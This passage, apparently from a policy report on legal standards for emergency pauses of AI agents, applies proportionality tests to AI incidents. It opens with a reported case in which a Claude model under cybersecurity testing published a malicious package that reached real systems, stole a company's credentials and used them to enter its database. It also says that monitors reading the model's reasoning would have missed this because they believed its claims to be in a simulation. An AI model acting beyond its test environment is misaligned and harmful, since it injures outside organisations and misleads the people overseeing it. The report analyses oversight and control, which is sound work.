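According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company. The package sent back that company's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

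Nobody with the power to order a pause knew what was happening, so nobody could have ordered one in time. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July while searching old test records. It had found three cases by then and could reach two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

A general pause would also have been far too broad. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no sign of coordination between agents. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day it realised that its tests might have reached the internet. This paused one dangerous activity and left ordinary customers online.

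The incident supports automatic controls, provided they monitor what a model does. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked it. Other monitors, which review the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because they relied on the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Officials deciding whether to end a pause should therefore be wary of a model's own account of why it misbehaved.

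The court-order standard would not have applied, because 15 infected systems fall far short of its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied either, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing". That exclusion makes sense for a test that stays inside the laboratory, but this one did not. Under a precautionary standard, a regulator who knew the facts would have had good grounds to halt the tests, but no grounds to halt anything else.

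### A compromised plugin on two million agents

A larger case, with invented numbers, shows how the necessity test would work. Suppose that 2,000,000 agents use one tool gateway, and 8,000 of them run a compromised plugin that steals money from their users. The attackers have copied the plugin under many names, so the gateway's operator cannot block it by name. Engineers can build a filter that recognises the plugin's behaviour, which would catch 95% of the compromised agents and wrongly stop 1% of the clean ones.

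| Measure | Compromised agents stopped | Clean agents stopped | Clean agents stopped for each compromised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8,000 | 1,992,000 | 249 |
| Filter | 7,600 | 19,920 | 2.6 |
| What the full pause adds to the filter | 400 | 1,972,080 | 4,930 |

The filter misses 400 compromised agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents it stops are clean because compromised ones are so rare. Owners of the clean agents would need a quick way to restart them. Still, the filter causes 1% of the collateral damage of a full pause.

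Under the German version of necessity, the filter does not count as an alternative because it is less effective, so the full pause passes this stage. The judge then asks whether stopping the last 400 compromised agents justifies stopping almost two million clean ones. German judges can be more flexible in practice. Bilchitz describes a case in which they struck down a ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. They held that labels would protect consumers equally well, although a ban would plainly have prevented more mistakes. Judges who reasoned that way might accept a 95% filter as an alternative to the full pause.

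Under *Oakes*, as the Indian Supreme Court read it, the full pause fails because the filter is milder. The problem with this reading is that the pause would also fail if the filter caught only 20% of the compromised agents, or if the operator could email everyone a warning instead.

Bilchitz would first ask whether the filter is feasible and whether it achieves the goal in a real and substantial way. If each compromised agent steals about the same amount, catching 95% of them prevents about 95% of the thefts, and the full pause fails the comparison with the filter. Bilchitz discusses an Israeli case in which the army's proposed route for a separation barrier gave slightly more security than the alternatives but did much more harm to Palestinians. The judges held that the route passed the necessity stage and rejected it only in the final balancing, but Bilchitz thinks they could have rejected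 it for lack of necessity.

A careful German judge would therefore probably reach the same result as Bilchitz by different reasoning. The choice of version matters more when judges defer to the government in the final balance, because they would then uphold the full pause under the German test without seriously applying the filter.

The percentage caught can mislead, however, when the harm does not depend on the number of agents. In the trading experiments, one safeguard stopped agents from acting on a fake headline until a second source had confirmed it. When this safeguard failed for half of 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs. If any one of the 400 missed agents could shut down a power grid, the filter would not achieve the goal in a real and substantial way, and a full pause might be justified. But no run crashed when hard limits and a fast rule-based control were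 added, a remedy short of a full pause.

Time changes the answer too. Suppose that engineers need two hours to build the filter and three days to remove the plugin everywhere. One agent stopped for one hour counts as one agent-hour:

| Response over 72 hours | Clean agent-hours lost | Compromised agent-hours left running |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause throughout | 143.4 million | 0 |
| Full pause for 2 hours, then the filter | 5.4 million | 28,000 |
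| Nothing for 2 hours, then the filter | 1.4 million | 44,000 |

The two-hour pause is much easier to defend than the three-day one. Under the German version, it passes because nothing equally effective is ready yet. Under Bilchitz's version, the filter is not a feasible alternative during those two hours because engineers have not yet built it. The French ruling on TikTok in New Caledonia similarly allowed a complete block only until officials could put something milder in place.

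*Oakes* is harder to satisfy. The plugin steals money, so the operator might be able to block agents' payments for two hours and leave their other work alone. On the strict reading, even the short pause would fail the test simply because that option exists. On Bilchitz's reading, the pause would fail only if blocking payments stopped most of the theft, which seems likely here. Blocking payments would achieve nothing if the plugin were deleting medical records instead.

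The example suggests that a law need not apply one standard throughout an emergency. Automatic limits could stop individual agents within seconds. An official with reasonable grounds could order a broader pause for a few hours, and anything longer would have to pass the full proportionality test before an independent reviewer. The catastrophic threshold would apply only to withdrawing a whole model indefinitely. This combination is this report's analysis rather than a proposal from any one source. Under it, an official could keep renewing the short pause to avoid the stricter test.

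### What a pause order would need

A statute should first specify who may order a pause and which services the order can reach. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal for the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, would assess the danger, and the Commerce Department's export bureau could restrict a model only on the center's written finding. Listing the covered services in the statute is better than letting officials guess at their own powers. A fixed list may soon go out of date, but the legislature can amend it. The AI Kill Switch Act's coverage is already out of date, because it includes only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and might not reach a small gateway with two million agents on it.

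The order also needs written reasons that identify the threat, the evidence and the narrower measures that officials rejected. Nobody will know all this in the first few minutes, so an official could write a single paragraph at once and the rest within a day. Rasser thinks a testing agency could check a specific claim about a model within 72 hours, because it would already have tested the model before release. A full written determination would follow within 30 days.

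Officials should name the plugin, accounts, tools or region that an order covers, and go no wider than the evidence supports. The attackers may respond by moving to copies that the order does not mention, so officials should be able to widen it in steps, as long as they explain each one. This will be easier if providers have practised. According to TechRound, the British amendment would make data centre operators hold emergency exercises. An exercise could test whether an operator can stop one plugin without stopping everything.

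Hospitals, emergency services and basic payments should keep running during a pause. But exempting the agents that run them would give attackers a strong reason to compromise those agents, which could also do the most damage. It would be safer to keep the services running without their usual agents, for example by switching a hospital to a backup system, an earlier model or human staff. Agents should also finish or reverse what they are doing before they stop, so that money is not withdrawn from one account without being paid into another. That could give a compromised agent a few more seconds to act, which may be too long in some attacks.

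A full pause should expire within hours and a narrower one within days, unless officials renew it with new evidence. The Atlantic Council suggests 30 days for emergency orders, which may suit a restriction on one model but seems much too long for a gateway that millions of agents use. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry. Attackers may wait for a published deadline to pass. Renewal addresses this, but it also allows chains of successive orders like those seen in India, so the law should cap the total length of a pause that officials can impose without a judge's approval.

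Publishing an order that describes a security flaw may teach others to exploit it, so officials can withhold the technical details until engineers have fixed the flaw. As with a shutdown order, they should still publish who issued the order, under which law and when it expires. The order should lapse if nobody publishes those facts within a few hours.

Someone outside the issuing department should review every order, without waiting for a complaint. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that wanted a quick answer would first have to ask the official who issued the order to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives its customers no such right. Judges may lack the expertise to question engineers' decisions in an emergency, and many would defer to them. A standing panel with its own technical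 staff would do better, and customers should be able to give it evidence of how the pause has harmed them. The panel should rule even after a short pause has ended, because the next official to consider one will want to know whether the last was lawful.
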